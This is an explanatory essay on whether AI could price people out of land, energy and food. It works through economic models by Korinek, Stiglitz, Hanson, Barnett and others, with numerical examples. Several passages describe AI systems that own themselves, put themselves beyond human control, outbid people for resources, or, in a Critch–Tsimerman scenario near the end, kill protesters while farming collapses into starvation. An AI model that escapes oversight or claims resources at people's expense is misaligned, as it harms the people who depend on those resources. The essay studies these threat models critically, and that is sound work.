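# Could people be priced out of land, energy and food in an economy run by AI?

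## What it means to be priced out of subsistence

People are priced out of subsistence when they can no longer afford the food, water, shelter and energy they need to stay alive. This is a proposed way that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause mass deprivation or death without violence, lawbreaking or the seizure of anyone's property. In this scenario, AI systems, or the people and firms that own them, buy up land, electricity and raw materials through voluntary sales, which drives up prices faster than some people's incomes rise.

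*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) is an early statement of the claim by economists. It describes a future in which AI systems multiply and compete for land and energy until ordinary people, on their limited incomes, can no longer afford either. Real incomes eventually fall so low that the human population shrinks. Because people now largely choose how many children to have, the population could shrink without a famine if a growing number decided they could not afford the space and schooling for a family large enough to replace themselves.

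*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could gradually lose influence over society, describes a similar outcome. It uses the term "absolute disempowerment" for a situation in which people struggle to meet basic needs in an ostensibly wealthy economy. Under "relative disempowerment", people keep their purchasing power while their share of the economy shrinks. Only absolute disempowerment counts as being priced out of subsistence. If a household's income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold, its share of the economy falls by 98%, but it can still buy as much food as before if food prices have no more than doubled.

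Korinek and Stiglitz add the condition, in a footnote, that very capable AI systems do not use their powers to override property rights. AI systems that seized farmland would pose a different danger, with different remedies.

### The subsistence condition

A household can stay alive by lawful means if

wages + property income + transfers ≥ price of the subsistence bundle.

The subsistence bundle is the food, water, shelter and energy a household's members need to survive. Property income covers interest, dividends, profits and rents, and should also include the rent a family saves by living in its own house. Transfers are what others give the household, such as pensions, benefits, charity and help from relatives. The economist Amartya Sen uses the term "entitlement" for everything a person can legally obtain from such sources. A household can also sell what it owns to get through a bad year,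 but it can sell each possession only once.

For a hypothetical household of four, the subsistence bundle costs $1,200 a month: $600 for food, $400 for shelter and $200 for energy and water.

| Situation | Wages | Property income | Transfers | Price of bundle | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2,400 | 50 | 150 | 1,200 | +1,400 |
| Wages fall by three quarters | 600 | 50 | 150 | 1,200 | −400 |
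| The bundle costs two and a half times as much | 2,400 | 50 | 150 | 3,000 | −400 |
| Wages halve and the bundle costs half as much again | 1,200 | 50 | 150 | 1,800 | −400 |

In each of the last three rows, the household falls $400 short of what it needs. The last row is perhaps the most worrying, because it combines two changes and the family could have withstood either one alone.

Most of the disagreement over AI and subsistence is about a term in this inequality. Some economists expect machines to drive wages down. Others worry more that machines will raise the right-hand side by bidding up the prices of the land and energy that go into the bundle. Among those who doubt the danger, some expect people to keep earning enough, some expect them to live off property, and some expect governments to make up the difference. An extra $400 a month from any of these sources would be enough for the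 household in the table.

Most income currently comes from wages. Kulveit and colleagues put labor's share of US economic output at around 60 percent, a figure that has barely changed in over a century.

The terms also affect each other. Rising land prices increase the cost of the bundle, but they also increase landowners' incomes. A benefit fixed in dollars buys less as the bundle's price rises, so Korinek and Stiglitz suggest an income that is regularly adjusted to keep pace with the prices of scarce resources.

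### Where wages and rents come from

An input's marginal product is the extra output that one more unit of it brings. In the standard economic account, a competitive market sets the wage at labor's marginal product, because a firm that pays a worker more than the worker adds will lose money, and a firm that pays less will lose the worker to a rival. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that pay in real labor markets also depends partly on bargaining power, so the rule is better read as describing which way wages drift over time.

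How much a worker adds to output depends on the resources available to work with. The essay *Four scenarios of job reducing AI* gives the example of a farmer with no land, tractor or seeds, who produces very little however hard he works.

Suppose a farm has 100 acres and its harvest in tons equals the square root of workers times acres. With 100 workers, it produces 100 tons. A 101st worker would add about half a ton, so the wage is half a ton and the workers together earn 50 tons. The landowner gets the other 50. Economists call this rent, meaning income an owner receives because what they own is scarce and nobody can make more of it. Land here is a fixed factor, an input whose supply investment cannot increase.

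Suppose the farm adds 300 machines, each able to do exactly what a farmhand does. Economists call such machines perfect substitutes for human labor, and an employer will pay a person no more than the same work costs from a machine. The farm now has the equivalent of 400 workers on the same 100 acres. The harvest doubles to 200 tons, but one more worker now adds only a quarter of a ton, so the wage halves. The landowner's rent doubles to 100 tons, the machines' owners collect 75, and the 100 human workers share the remaining 25.

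Korinek and Stiglitz prove a general version of this. An additional machine earns its marginal product, and the owners of the complementary input gain exactly what existing workers lose.

The result depends on the land staying fixed. If the farm could also quadruple its acreage, the harvest would be 400 tons and the wage would return to half a ton. Korinek and Stiglitz similarly find that if investors can multiply every input along with the machines, people's share of total income falls toward zero, but their wages need not fall. The conclusions of much of the formal work on wages under artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do all the work people can do, with robots where needed) therefore depend on which inputs stay scarce and for how long.

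Even a steady wage can leave people worse off if food and shelter become more expensive while other goods get cheaper. Suppose a worker earns $2,400 a month, a refrigerator costs $600, and the household's monthly food and shelter cost $1,000. The wage buys four refrigerators, or the food and shelter 2.4 times over. Then machines halve the wage to $1,200, robot factories cut the price of a refrigerator to $100, and competition for land raises the cost of food and shelter to $1,500. The wage now buys twelve refrigerators, three times as many as before, but only 0.8 of the food and shelter, a fall of two thirds.

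In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) argues that only relative prices matter, and that when one good becomes cheaper relative to another, the second necessarily becomes more expensive relative to the first. He uses this point to dispute the idea, common in Silicon Valley, that AGI will make everything cheap. He thinks computers, robots and human labor could lose value relative to housing, energy and food. Housing in a crowded city is the clearest example, because land makes up so much of its price. Food is a less clear case, because its price also covers machinery, transport and shop work, which automation should make cheaper. More expensive farmland would therefore not necessarily make food more expensive.

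### Malthusian dynamics and the way out of them

The fixed supply of land has limited people's incomes before. The English economist Thomas Malthus described how in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). When a better harvest or a new technique lifts incomes above subsistence, more children survive. They grow up to work the same land, where each added worker produces less than the one before, and wages fall back to where they started. Technical progress therefore produces a larger population that is about as poor as before. Korinek writes the economy of that age as output = A × F(land, labor), where A stands for technology and hardly changes. Land was the valuable asset, and one more person was economically dispensable.

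The same mechanism raises wages when the population falls. If the farm above loses half its workers, the survivors' wage rises by about 41 percent. Something like this happened in England, where plague repeatedly cut the population. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates that productivity did not grow before 1600 and that these swings in population heavily influenced real wages. It also finds that the pull back toward subsistence, known as the "iron law of wages", was weak. Wages could stay away from subsistence for long stretches even before the Industrial Revolution.

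Industrial economies escaped subsistence through several changes at once. Korinek and Stiglitz credit capital accumulation and rapid technical progress, which kept production ahead of what people needed to survive, and the choice to have fewer children, which kept population growth from absorbing all the gains. Korinek estimates that output in advanced countries has grown about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution. The pattern of scarcity also changed. In his model of the industrial economy, output = A × F(capital, labor), and labor becomes the bottleneck that everyone has to pay for because factories and machines can multiply while the number of workers stays fixed.

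Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity in England grew by only 2 percent per decade between 1600 and 1800 and 5 percent per decade between 1810 and 1860. Much of the faster growth in output came from land becoming less important in production. Adding workers to a field lowers output per worker more than adding them to a mill does.

AGI would undo at least one of these changes. In Korinek's third equation, output = A × F(capital, labor + machines), manufacturers can add to the supply of labor at will, so labor stops being scarce. Smaller families limited the growth of the human population, but they would not limit the number of machines, which can grow as fast as factories can build hardware. We can't tell from the equation alone whether land and energy would then become the bottleneck again.

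The machine version is also harsher than Malthus's original, in which wages could not stay below subsistence for long because people starved, labor became scarcer, and wages recovered. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, points out that this floor disappears once machines can do the same work. If people drop out of the workforce, machines replace them, and the lowest sustainable wage becomes the cost of running a machine. That cost is mostly energy and could be far below the cost of feeding a person.

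### Three claims that people confuse

"AI will make people poor" can mean that wages fall, that wages fall below subsistence, or that people fall below subsistence. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next.

Wages in industrial economies could fall a long way before the average worker went hungry. Korinek puts the average return to labor in these economies at about twenty times what a person needs to subsist. If the price of subsistence goods didn't change, a 90 percent wage cut would still leave the average worker with twice the cost of subsistence, though it would ruin many people with mortgages. Many other people, especially in poor countries, already live much closer to subsistence.

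Wages fall below subsistence when a worker's full pay no longer covers that worker's own food and shelter. In practice, such wages would probably show up as unemployment because, as Korinek and Stiglitz note, employers have little reason to hire at a wage too low to keep workers fit for the job. Barnett defends the claim that wages will fall below subsistence, and his probabilities apply only to that claim. He adds in a note that he is not arguing that people will starve, because they could live on dividends, government welfare and charity.

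People fall below subsistence only when their total resources, not just their wages, are less than the cost of subsistence. Children and most retired people earn no wage today, yet in rich countries nearly all of them eat. A pensioner on a small fixed income, meanwhile, can go hungry if food prices double, even when average wages are high. So a collapse in wages isn't enough by itself to price people out, and some people can be priced out without one.

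### Who does the bidding

At first, a family that rents its home is affected the same way whether the higher bid for the land comes from a rich investor who wants a data center there or from an AI system acting for itself, because the rent goes up in both cases. The cases differ in where the machines' earnings end up.

If people own the AI, its earnings are legally their property income. Whether most people can afford subsistence then depends on how many have a claim to that income and on what governments tax. Mass deprivation in this case would be an extreme form of inequality between people.

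Korinek and Stiglitz also consider the case in which people do not or cannot assert ownership of AI systems. The systems then earn, spend and reinvest on their own account, and none of the profit reaches human shareholders. People would receive only what the machines paid them for land, labor or anything else they could still sell. Korinek and Stiglitz think people could keep control of systems near their own level of intelligence, for instance by threatening to switch off the computers. They doubt this would work against far more intelligent systems, and compare it to a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults. Kulveit and colleagues also say that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves".

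An intermediate case is a company with human shareholders in which AI systems make every decision and reinvest all profit in more computing. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms in this direction, since firms that insist on close human oversight would fall behind. But as long as property law holds, the shareholders can sell their shares or vote for a dividend, and a household with enough shares could pay for its food.

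## The case that human wages fall below the cost of living

David Ricardo recognized in 1821 that machines able to replace workers could dramatically affect wages. Wages have risen a great deal since then, because machines took over some tasks and made people more productive at the rest. Anyone who expects wages to fall below the cost of living has to explain why machines would stop raising them.

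### Machines that help and machines that replace

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put helpful machines and replacement machines into a single growth model, which he circulated in 1998. Output in the model is

output = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ, where L = H + U.

L is labor, which the model treats as the sum of human workers (H) and machines intelligent enough to do a person's job (U). M stands for ordinary computers, K for all other capital (including factories, roads and education), and A for the general level of technology.

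As long as a machine that could do a person's job costs more than the person, nobody builds one and U is zero. Wages then rise in step with output per person, and cheaper ordinary computers help to raise them. Computer prices keep falling, though, and at some point a machine worker costs no more than a human one. From then on, investors buy machines whenever the wage is higher than the cost of owning one, so

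wage = price of a machine × (interest rate + rate at which the price is falling).

Suppose a machine that can do one worker's job costs $100,000, the interest rate is 5 percent and machine prices halve every two years. In the first year, the owner gives up $5,000 in interest and the machine loses about $29,000 of its value, so it has to earn about $34,000. A person doing the same job can't earn more than that. Two years later, the machine costs $50,000 and the wage is about $17,000. Six months after that, the wage no longer covers the $14,400 a year that the household in the earlier table needs.

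Hanson chose what he considered conservative numbers. He set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, with population growing 1.5 percent a year, general technology improving 1 percent a year and computer prices halving every two years. Without machine intelligence, the world economy grows 4.3 percent a year and doubles every 16 years. With it, the economy grows 45 percent a year and doubles every 18 months, because the workforce can now expand as fast as factories can build machines. The number of workers, most of them machines, grows even faster than output, so output per worker falls and wages fall with it. (Hanson adds that people's total incomes could still rise quickly if they kept a constant share of the capital.)

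In a more gradual version, Hanson ranks jobs by how much better people are at them than computers, and computers take over the jobs in order, starting where people's advantage is smallest. If that advantage has an upper limit, wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices. If it keeps growing quickly enough toward the top of the ranking, wages could rise forever. AGI, as defined above, would rule out endlessly rising wages unless customers insisted on human workers.

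In the model, investors can produce any kind of capital instantly, so it is a poor guide to timing. Hanson also cited a projection from historical growth trends in which the median date for the economy to start doubling every one to two years was around 2025. World output is still growing by only a few percent a year.

### When one input stays scarce

Korinek and Stiglitz reach a similar conclusion in three steps, which they number as observations. Observation 1 is the transfer described earlier, in which an extra machine takes income from existing workers and gives it to the owners of whatever the workers use. The proof is short. If doubling every input doubles output, then paying each input its marginal product uses up the whole output exactly:

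(people + machines) × wage + capital × return on capital = output.

Adding one more machine raises output by the value of one wage, all of which goes to pay for the machine's work. Any gain for the owners of capital must therefore come out of the pay of the people and machines already at work.

In Observation 2, investors can build more of everything, so wages need not fall in the long run. But wages can be lower until factories and equipment catch up with the machines. Korinek and Stiglitz cite work by Andrew Berg and colleagues in which the rest of the capital stock takes decades to adjust to a major labor-saving technology.

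Wages can also fall in this case if robots keep getting cheaper. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025), a survey of growth models, describes an economy in which investors choose between equipment and robots. When robots become cheaper, investors buy more of them for each piece of equipment, so every worker, human or robot, has less equipment to use. If owners of equipment receive a third of output and robot prices halve every two years, general technology would have to improve by about 12 percent a year to keep wages from falling.

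Observation 3 adds an input that nobody can make more of, such as land. With that input fixed, wages fall even if factories multiply along with the machines, and the landowners collect the gains, as on the farm in the earlier example. Barnett explains the same point by imagining a second, identical Earth, which would double total output. If we doubled only the people, machines and buildings on our own Earth, output would less than double, so output per worker would fall.

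Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulated how wages change when one input to production is in fixed supply. In their business-as-usual scenario, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, some tasks always need people, and wages rise indefinitely. They then added a fixed input, which they call minerals or matter, that receives 10 percent of output. With this input, wages peak after about 10 years, and after about 25 years labor is no longer scarce. From that point a person earns only what a machine earns, even though there are still tasks that machines can't do. The fixed input reduces the return on new capital, so investors stop adding capital before there is enough to keep labor scarce. The model doesn't include food or housing, so we can't use it to judge whether that wage would be enough to live on.

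The outlook for wages is better in models without a fixed input. In *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025), labor's share of output goes to zero, while wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace a person's work. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo as saying that average wages are higher after AGI if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. That condition fails if land or energy is also scarce.

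### Why the wage floor disappears

In Malthus's economy, hunger put a floor under wages, but that floor disappears once machines can do people's work. Suppose a household needs $40 a day, the wage is $20, and a machine that can do the same job costs $5 a day to own and run. Each machine earns its owner $15 a day more than it costs, so investors add machines and the wage keeps falling toward $5. Comparative advantage may still leave people with some work, but it doesn't guarantee that the work pays enough to buy food.

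The argument that wages could fall below human subsistence therefore requires machines that cost less to maintain than people. Hanson states this condition explicitly, and Barnett thinks machines will eventually meet it. People get tired, lose concentration and forget things, so a machine without these limits could do more work per unit of energy even if its hardware were no more efficient than a brain.

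Food is also an expensive form of energy. A person who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day takes in about 2.8 kilowatt-hours, which would cost 28 cents as electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The household in the earlier table spends $5 a day per person on food. A machine that used ten times as much energy as a person would cost $2.80 a day to power. It would also need hardware, repairs and perhaps a robot body, and for many physical jobs those costs may keep machines more expensive than people for a long time.

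### How far wages fall in an example

How much land matters depends on how large a part it plays in production and how easily other inputs can replace it. Suppose that

output = A × labor^0.6 × capital^0.3 × land^0.1.

Labor then receives 60 percent of output, capital 30 percent and land 10 percent, however much of each there is. If machines multiply labor and capital 1,000-fold while land and technology stay the same, output rises about 500-fold. Output per worker, human or machine, halves, and so does the wage. If technology (A) also doubled, the wage would not fall.

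These wages are measured in general goods, the average mix of everything the economy produces. A wage that holds steady in general goods can still fall steeply when measured in land.

Land does much more damage to wages if it is hard to replace. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the formula above. Suppose it is 0.5:

output = A ÷ (0.9/X + 0.1/land), where X = labor^(2/3) × capital^(1/3).

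If all quantities start at 1, the three inputs begin with the same shares of output as before. But now output can never exceed ten times its starting level, however many machines and factories investors add. After a 1,000-fold expansion of machines and factories, land's share of output is 99 percent and the wage is about one ten-thousandth of its starting level.

The table compares these cases with one in which only labor grows. Technology stays constant in every case. The last column uses Korinek's estimate that the average return to labor in industrial economies is about twenty times subsistence, so a 95 percent cut would bring the average worker down to subsistence.

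| What grows | Elasticity between land and other inputs | Wage after a 1,000-fold expansion | Expansion that cuts the wage by 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor and capital | 1 | 50% of the original | 10 trillion-fold |
| Labor only | 1 | 6% | 1,800-fold |
| Labor and capital | 0.5 | 0.01% | 36-fold |

In the top row, land alone poses little threat to wages measured in general goods. A shortage of factories, power stations and equipment is far more dangerous, as long as other inputs can replace land fairly easily. If they can't, an expansion of less than fortyfold could be enough for a shortage of land to threaten wages.

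The evidence so far is closer to the top row. Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources receive less than 5 percent of output and that this share is not rising appreciably. If resources were very hard to replace, we would expect their share to have grown as the rest of the economy expanded. But we can't infer from this how easily producers could replace land after another 1,000-fold expansion, which is far outside anything economists have observed.

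### Whether technology can keep up

In the example, one doubling of technology restores the wage only temporarily, because better technology also makes machines more profitable, so investors build more of them. After A doubles and the wage recovers, another 1,000-fold expansion of labor and capital halves it again. At the growth rate in Hanson's model, that expansion takes about 15 years. Technology would have to double every 15 years to offset it, an improvement of nearly 5 percent a year, compared with the 1 percent Hanson assumed.

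Trammell and Korinek model an economy in which machines compete with human workers and land keeps a constant share of output. If that share is 5 percent, each 1 percent of technical progress eventually supports 20 percent growth in output. The number of machines grows just as fast, so output per machine stops rising, and so do the wages of people who compete with machines. Technical progress had a similar effect in Malthus's economy, where it increased the population without raising wages. Whether people can live on the resulting wage depends mainly on what a machine worker costs.

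This outcome takes time, and wages could rise a great deal first. Korinek and Suh also simulated an economy in which machines take over research and no input is fixed. Growth keeps accelerating, and wages eventually rise with it, even if automation has already made them collapse. The two simulations most relevant to this question therefore give opposite results for wages. Korinek and Suh expect fixed inputs to eventually hold back both production and research, but they say a model with both fixed inputs and automated research is beyond the scope of their paper.

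Wages also depend on whether land-saving inventions, such as vertical farms and more efficient solar panels, arrive as fast as the machines do. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, inventions that made each acre 1,000 times more useful would completely restore the wage after a 1,000-fold expansion. Korinek and Stiglitz expect market incentives to encourage such inventions, because they become the most profitable kind as land's share of output rises. In the long run, they expect all technical progress to go into saving land.

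In the newest projections for the next few years, neither explosive research nor scarce land matters much. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and the economy grows 15 percent a year. Wages in cognitive occupations end up 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, and wages in other occupations 34 percent higher. Faster research adds well under 1 percent to labor productivity because physical tasks still slow research down, although the paper describes this figure as a likely lower bound.

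These wages are far above subsistence for the average worker. But the model leaves out rapid advances in robotics and has no fixed input, so it can't show what happens once machines can do physical work too.

### How far ahead the limits lie

Trammell and Korinek doubt that natural resources will impose a hard limit on growth in the foreseeable future. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. The rare-earth metals in electronics exist in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so people could mine and refine more of them with enough energy.

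How soon energy use reaches that limit depends on how fast the economy grows. If energy use rose 2 percent a year, about today's pace, it would take about 430 years to grow 5,000-fold. If machines made the economy grow 45 percent a year, as in Hanson's model, it would take about 19 years. Greater efficiency or collecting energy in space would postpone the limit.

Barnett argues that technology has limits too. If productivity grew just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He considers this physically implausible and concludes that progress must eventually slow down. After that, more machines would keep pushing wages down, with no new inventions to push them back up.

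Barnett guesses that there is about a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. These are personal judgments, not results from a model. Over 20 years, the danger he describes is mostly a shortage of ordinary capital. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the US railroad network would be a huge undertaking. The middle row of the table shows this case, with labor growing about 1,800-fold and nothing else growing. That seems too pessimistic for an economy full of machines that can build railroads and power stations. Barnett accepts that they would help, and he thinks wages could plausibly rise for many years after AGI arrives.

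The 30,000-year calculation gives little support to the 100-year guess. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for a century is less than a threefold increase, and even 10 percent a year is only about a 14,000-fold increase. Neither is obviously impossible, so the calculation gives no reason to expect technology to reach its limits by 2125. The price of machines is a better reason to take the guess seriously. If a machine worker eventually costs less than a person's food and shelter, wages could fall below subsistence while technology is still improving. For this to happen, either machines must keep getting cheaper quickly or a scarce input must hold down the return on building more of them.

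## The case that machines outbid people for land and energy

Food and housing both take up land, so people could lose the means to live even if their wages, measured in general goods, barely changed.

### The wage measured in land

In the earlier example, output = A × labor^0.6 × capital^0.3 × land^0.1, so the wage is 0.6 × output ÷ total labor, counting both people and machines, and the rent on an acre is 0.1 × output ÷ land. Dividing the wage by the rent gives the number of acres a worker can afford to rent:

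wage measured in land = (0.6 ÷ 0.1) × (land ÷ total labor).

The amount of land a worker's wage can rent doesn't depend on output, so it doesn't depend on technology or capital either. An invention that doubles output doubles both the wage and the rent on an acre, so the worker can rent as much land as before.

Suppose there are two acres of usable land per worker at the start. A worker can then rent 12 acres for a year with a year's wage. If machines expand total labor 1,000-fold, the worker can rent only 0.012 acres, or about 520 square feet. If capital also grew 1,000-fold and technology doubled, the worker could still buy as many general goods as before but rent only a thousandth as much land.

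If it takes half an acre to feed a person, a 24-fold expansion is enough for the rent on that half acre to use up the whole wage. Better farming can postpone this, because a seed that doubles the harvest per acre halves the land each person needs. So technology still affects whether a worker can eat, even though it drops out of the formula. Food grown on hardly any land would largely protect people from rising rents.

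The fall is much steeper if other inputs can't easily replace land. With the elasticity of 0.5 used earlier, a 1,000-fold expansion of labor and capital cuts the amount of land a wage can rent to a millionth of what it was.

The formula applies to energy only if its supply is fixed. If power stations multiply as fast as machines, the wage measured in energy stays the same. The supply of land is harder to increase, and well-located land is even scarcer. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a city where wages hold steady but rich landowners take the best places near the center. Workers are worse off because they have to move to the edge and commute longer.

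### People and machines on the same farm

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, models this competition by treating people and machines alike. Both absorb resources, supply labor, and grow or shrink in number depending on how much they absorb. People eat food and machines use electricity, but Korinek told the Darden School of Business that the basic economic function is the same.

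In the simplest version,

Y = T^α × (A_h × L_h + A_m × L_m)^(1−α).

Y is output and T is a resource in fixed supply, such as land. L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, and A_h and A_m are the amounts of work that each human and each machine does. Landowners receive a share α of output.

An employer pays the same for a unit of work whoever does it, so a person's wage is A_h ÷ A_m times what a machine earns. If machines multiply until each earns just its upkeep, then

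human wage = machine upkeep × (A_h ÷ A_m).

If a machine that costs $5 a day to run does the work of four people instead of one, the human wage is $1.25 a day instead of $5. If a machine costs $20 a day but does the work of ten people, the wage is $2. Both wages are below the $10 a day per person that the household in the earlier table needs.

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) call labor "economically redundant" once the machines that replace it cost less than human subsistence. Korinek and Stiglitz expect machines to keep getting cheaper relative to human subsistence, because computing power per dollar doubles roughly every two years while human biology hardly changes.

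Whether people survive in this model depends on who owns the land. The farm described earlier has 100 acres, and its harvest in tons is the square root of the product of workers and acres. Suppose a person needs one ton a year to live, and a machine that does one person's work needs upkeep worth a quarter of a ton. People share the rent on their land equally, and so do machines. The numbers of people and machines rise or fall until each person and each machine gets just enough. The table shows the results.

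| Who owns the land | People | Machines | Harvest (tons) | Yearly wage for a person (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, with no machines on the farm | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.500 |
| People own all of it | 133 | 267 | 200 | 0.250 |
| People own half | 93 | 872 | 311 | 0.161 |
| People own a tenth | 22 | 1,443 | 383 | 0.131 |
| Machines own all of it | 0 | 1,600 | 400 | 0.125 |

When people own all the land, machines are good for them. The farm supports a third more people than before. A wage now covers only a quarter of what a person needs, but rent covers the rest. Korinek pictures this case as one where either people own everything, including the machines, or the machines are "emancipated but broke".

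When machines own land, rent covers part of their upkeep, so their numbers can keep growing after their wage has dropped below that upkeep. That growth pushes the human wage below machine upkeep too, to half of it in the last row.

Even people who own all the land benefit from machines only if the machines need little enough upkeep for the work they do. On this farm, a machine must do more than twice as much work per ton of upkeep as a person does, or it uses up more of the harvest than it adds.

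Korinek and Juelfs quote the economist Wassily Leontief, who in 1983 compared workers to the farm horses that tractors replaced. In this model, a person with no land is in much the same position as those horses, which owned no land either, but a person with enough land can live well without working.

### How land could change hands

Machines could come to own farmland without anyone breaking the law. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, lists several routes that respect property rights. Machines could start out with some property, or accumulate it because they are more productive or more patient than people.

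Land is worth more to a patient owner. Suppose an acre earns one ton of rent a year, forever. An owner who discounts the future by 5 percent a year values it at 20 tons, while a buyer who discounts by only 2 percent values it at 50 tons. If they agree on 30 tons, both are happy with the deal. But unless the seller invests the proceeds, the seller's grandchildren will own nothing and have to pay rent to somebody else. Korinek and Stiglitz add that very capable AI systems may also earn more from land than people can, and so could pay more for it. They therefore suggest restricting such sales.

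Korinek finds that if machines keep getting more productive, both the human wage and the number of humans approach zero in the long run, with three exceptions.

- **Machines hold no property.** People then keep all the rents, as in the second row of the table. This may be hard to maintain if the machines are much more intelligent than their owners.
- **The resources behind human goods are of no value to machines.** If machines ran on sunlight collected in deserts or in space, for instance, they would have no reason to bid for wheat fields. But land and energy are useful to both.
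- **Human labor is essential to something machines need.** AGI, as defined earlier, would rule this out on technical grounds, although a law could still require a human worker.

The slides give no proof of this result, and it seems to require that people keep losing land. Suppose that people could never lose their last ten acres, a tenth of the farm. If machine upkeep then fell by nine-tenths, the rent on those acres would grow so much that the number of people would rise from 22 to about 190 instead of dying out.

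### From gains from trade to smaller families

Korinek and Stiglitz describe a transition that would look beneficial for quite some time. At first, AI systems put only modest pressure on the prices of scarce resources, because people have little interest in much of what the systems need, such as silicon. Humanity as a whole gains from trading with very productive machines. The owners of whatever helps to build AI do especially well, and in 2017 Korinek and Stiglitz included skilled programmers among them. Even at this stage, people without useful skills see their incomes fall.

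As the machines multiply, they also start competing with people for land and energy, and people have to cut back. Korinek and Stiglitz mention some of the stranger ways technologists have proposed to do this, such as taking drugs that reduce how much food a person needs or moving into a simulated world that uses less energy.

Smaller families could then shrink the population without a famine. Suppose families have 1.4 children on average, when 2.1 would keep the population steady. Each generation is then two thirds the size of the one before. After five generations, or about 150 years, 13 percent of the original population is left, and after ten generations less than 2 percent.

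This would be hard to recognize while it was happening. Birth rates are already below replacement in most rich countries, where almost everyone can afford to eat, so a low birth rate alone wouldn't show that machines had priced people out.

The decline could also correct itself. If people keep their land and pass it on, each child in a smaller generation inherits more of it. In the example above, land per person rises by half each generation, and eventually larger families become affordable again. This correction fails if people sell their land, or if they want small families for reasons other than cost.

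### An economy of copied minds

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) gives the most detailed picture of an economy in which workers can be copied. Hanson assumes that the first cheap human-level AI will be the emulation, or "em", a computer simulation of a particular human brain. Once an emulation has trained as a lawyer, its owner can run a million copies that are all good lawyers.

In an interview, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson explains what would set their pay. The wage for a type of job falls to

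hardware and running costs + (training cost ÷ number of copies) + a small extra.

The extra is the amount needed to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. If training a lawyer costs $300,000 and there are a million copies, training adds only 30 cents to the cost of each copy, so almost all of the wage pays for hardware and power.

Hanson estimates that nearly all wages would fall to at most about four times these running costs by the time 1,000 people had been scanned to make emulations that compete for jobs. If hardware and power cost $500 a year, those wages would be at most about $2,000 a year, less than the $3,600 per person that the household in the earlier table needs.

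The argument depends on enough emulations being willing to be copied. It also assumes, as Hanson says in a passage quoted in a review on Econlib, that they don't organize to avoid competing with each other. A minimum wage could keep pay up, but he expects places that enforced one to lose business to places that didn't.

Competition for land is very uneven in this economy because emulations gain so much from being close together that they crowd into a few hot, dense cities. Cooling pipes take up about half the volume of these cities. In an earlier IEEE Spectrum essay, *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson imagines billions of robots a few millimeters tall living in the space of one present-day skyscraper and paying "astronomical rents that would exclude most humans".

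People outside the cities might hardly notice. Hanson told MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, that emulations would leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while". That period may be short by human standards, because he expects the economy to double every few weeks. If emulations used a thousandth of the world's land and their use doubled every month, they would need all of it in ten months. Building upward and using land more efficiently would postpone this, and Hanson expects cities to become very dense.

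Hanson doesn't expect most people to starve. In his scenario, people can no longer earn wages, but they live comfortably on their investments, and their total wealth rises quickly even as their share of all wealth falls. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) objects to Hanson calling such people marginal. He argues that if a group owned 90 percent of the world's financial assets and housing, we would call it fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge.

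But total wealth doesn't show how people who own none of it would fare. Hanson told io9 that most humans would need assets such as stocks or real estate to survive, and that those without them "may or may not get charity from other humans". His view on this point is close to Korinek's.

Some of the book's technical forecasts now look unlikely. Hanson thought other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived, but AI software has since advanced much faster than brain emulation. This barely weakens the argument about wages, which assumes only that capable workers are cheap to copy. The forecast of dense cities is less certain, since it depends partly on emulations wanting to meet each other without delay.

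### Solar panels on farmland

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story in which the competition for land ends in mass starvation. The paper classifies the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans, and uses this story as an example of how that could happen without anyone setting out to kill humanity.

In the story, robots become common from 2027 and gradually gain legal rights. In 2030 they join the workforce as legal persons and soon become the world's main producers and consumers. Only a tiny fraction of people still matter economically, because they own robots. In more and more regions, landowners earn more from solar panels and other infrastructure for machines than from crops. Food supplies dwindle, and most of the remaining people die within a few years of the world abandoning agriculture.

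The story isn't entirely peaceful, since robots kill some people who protest violently. Critch and Tsimerman present it as a possibility to avoid rather than a forecast, so its dates matter less than whether farming could disappear this way.

Suppose an acre of crops feeds two people, who each pay $300 a year for the food. Growing it costs $200, so the landowner keeps $400. If a solar company offers $1,000 a year for the acre, the owner will keep growing food only if the crop sells for at least $1,200, or $600 per person. As owners switch to solar panels, food becomes scarcer and its price rises toward that level. People who can't pay $600 then go without, even though the land could have fed them.

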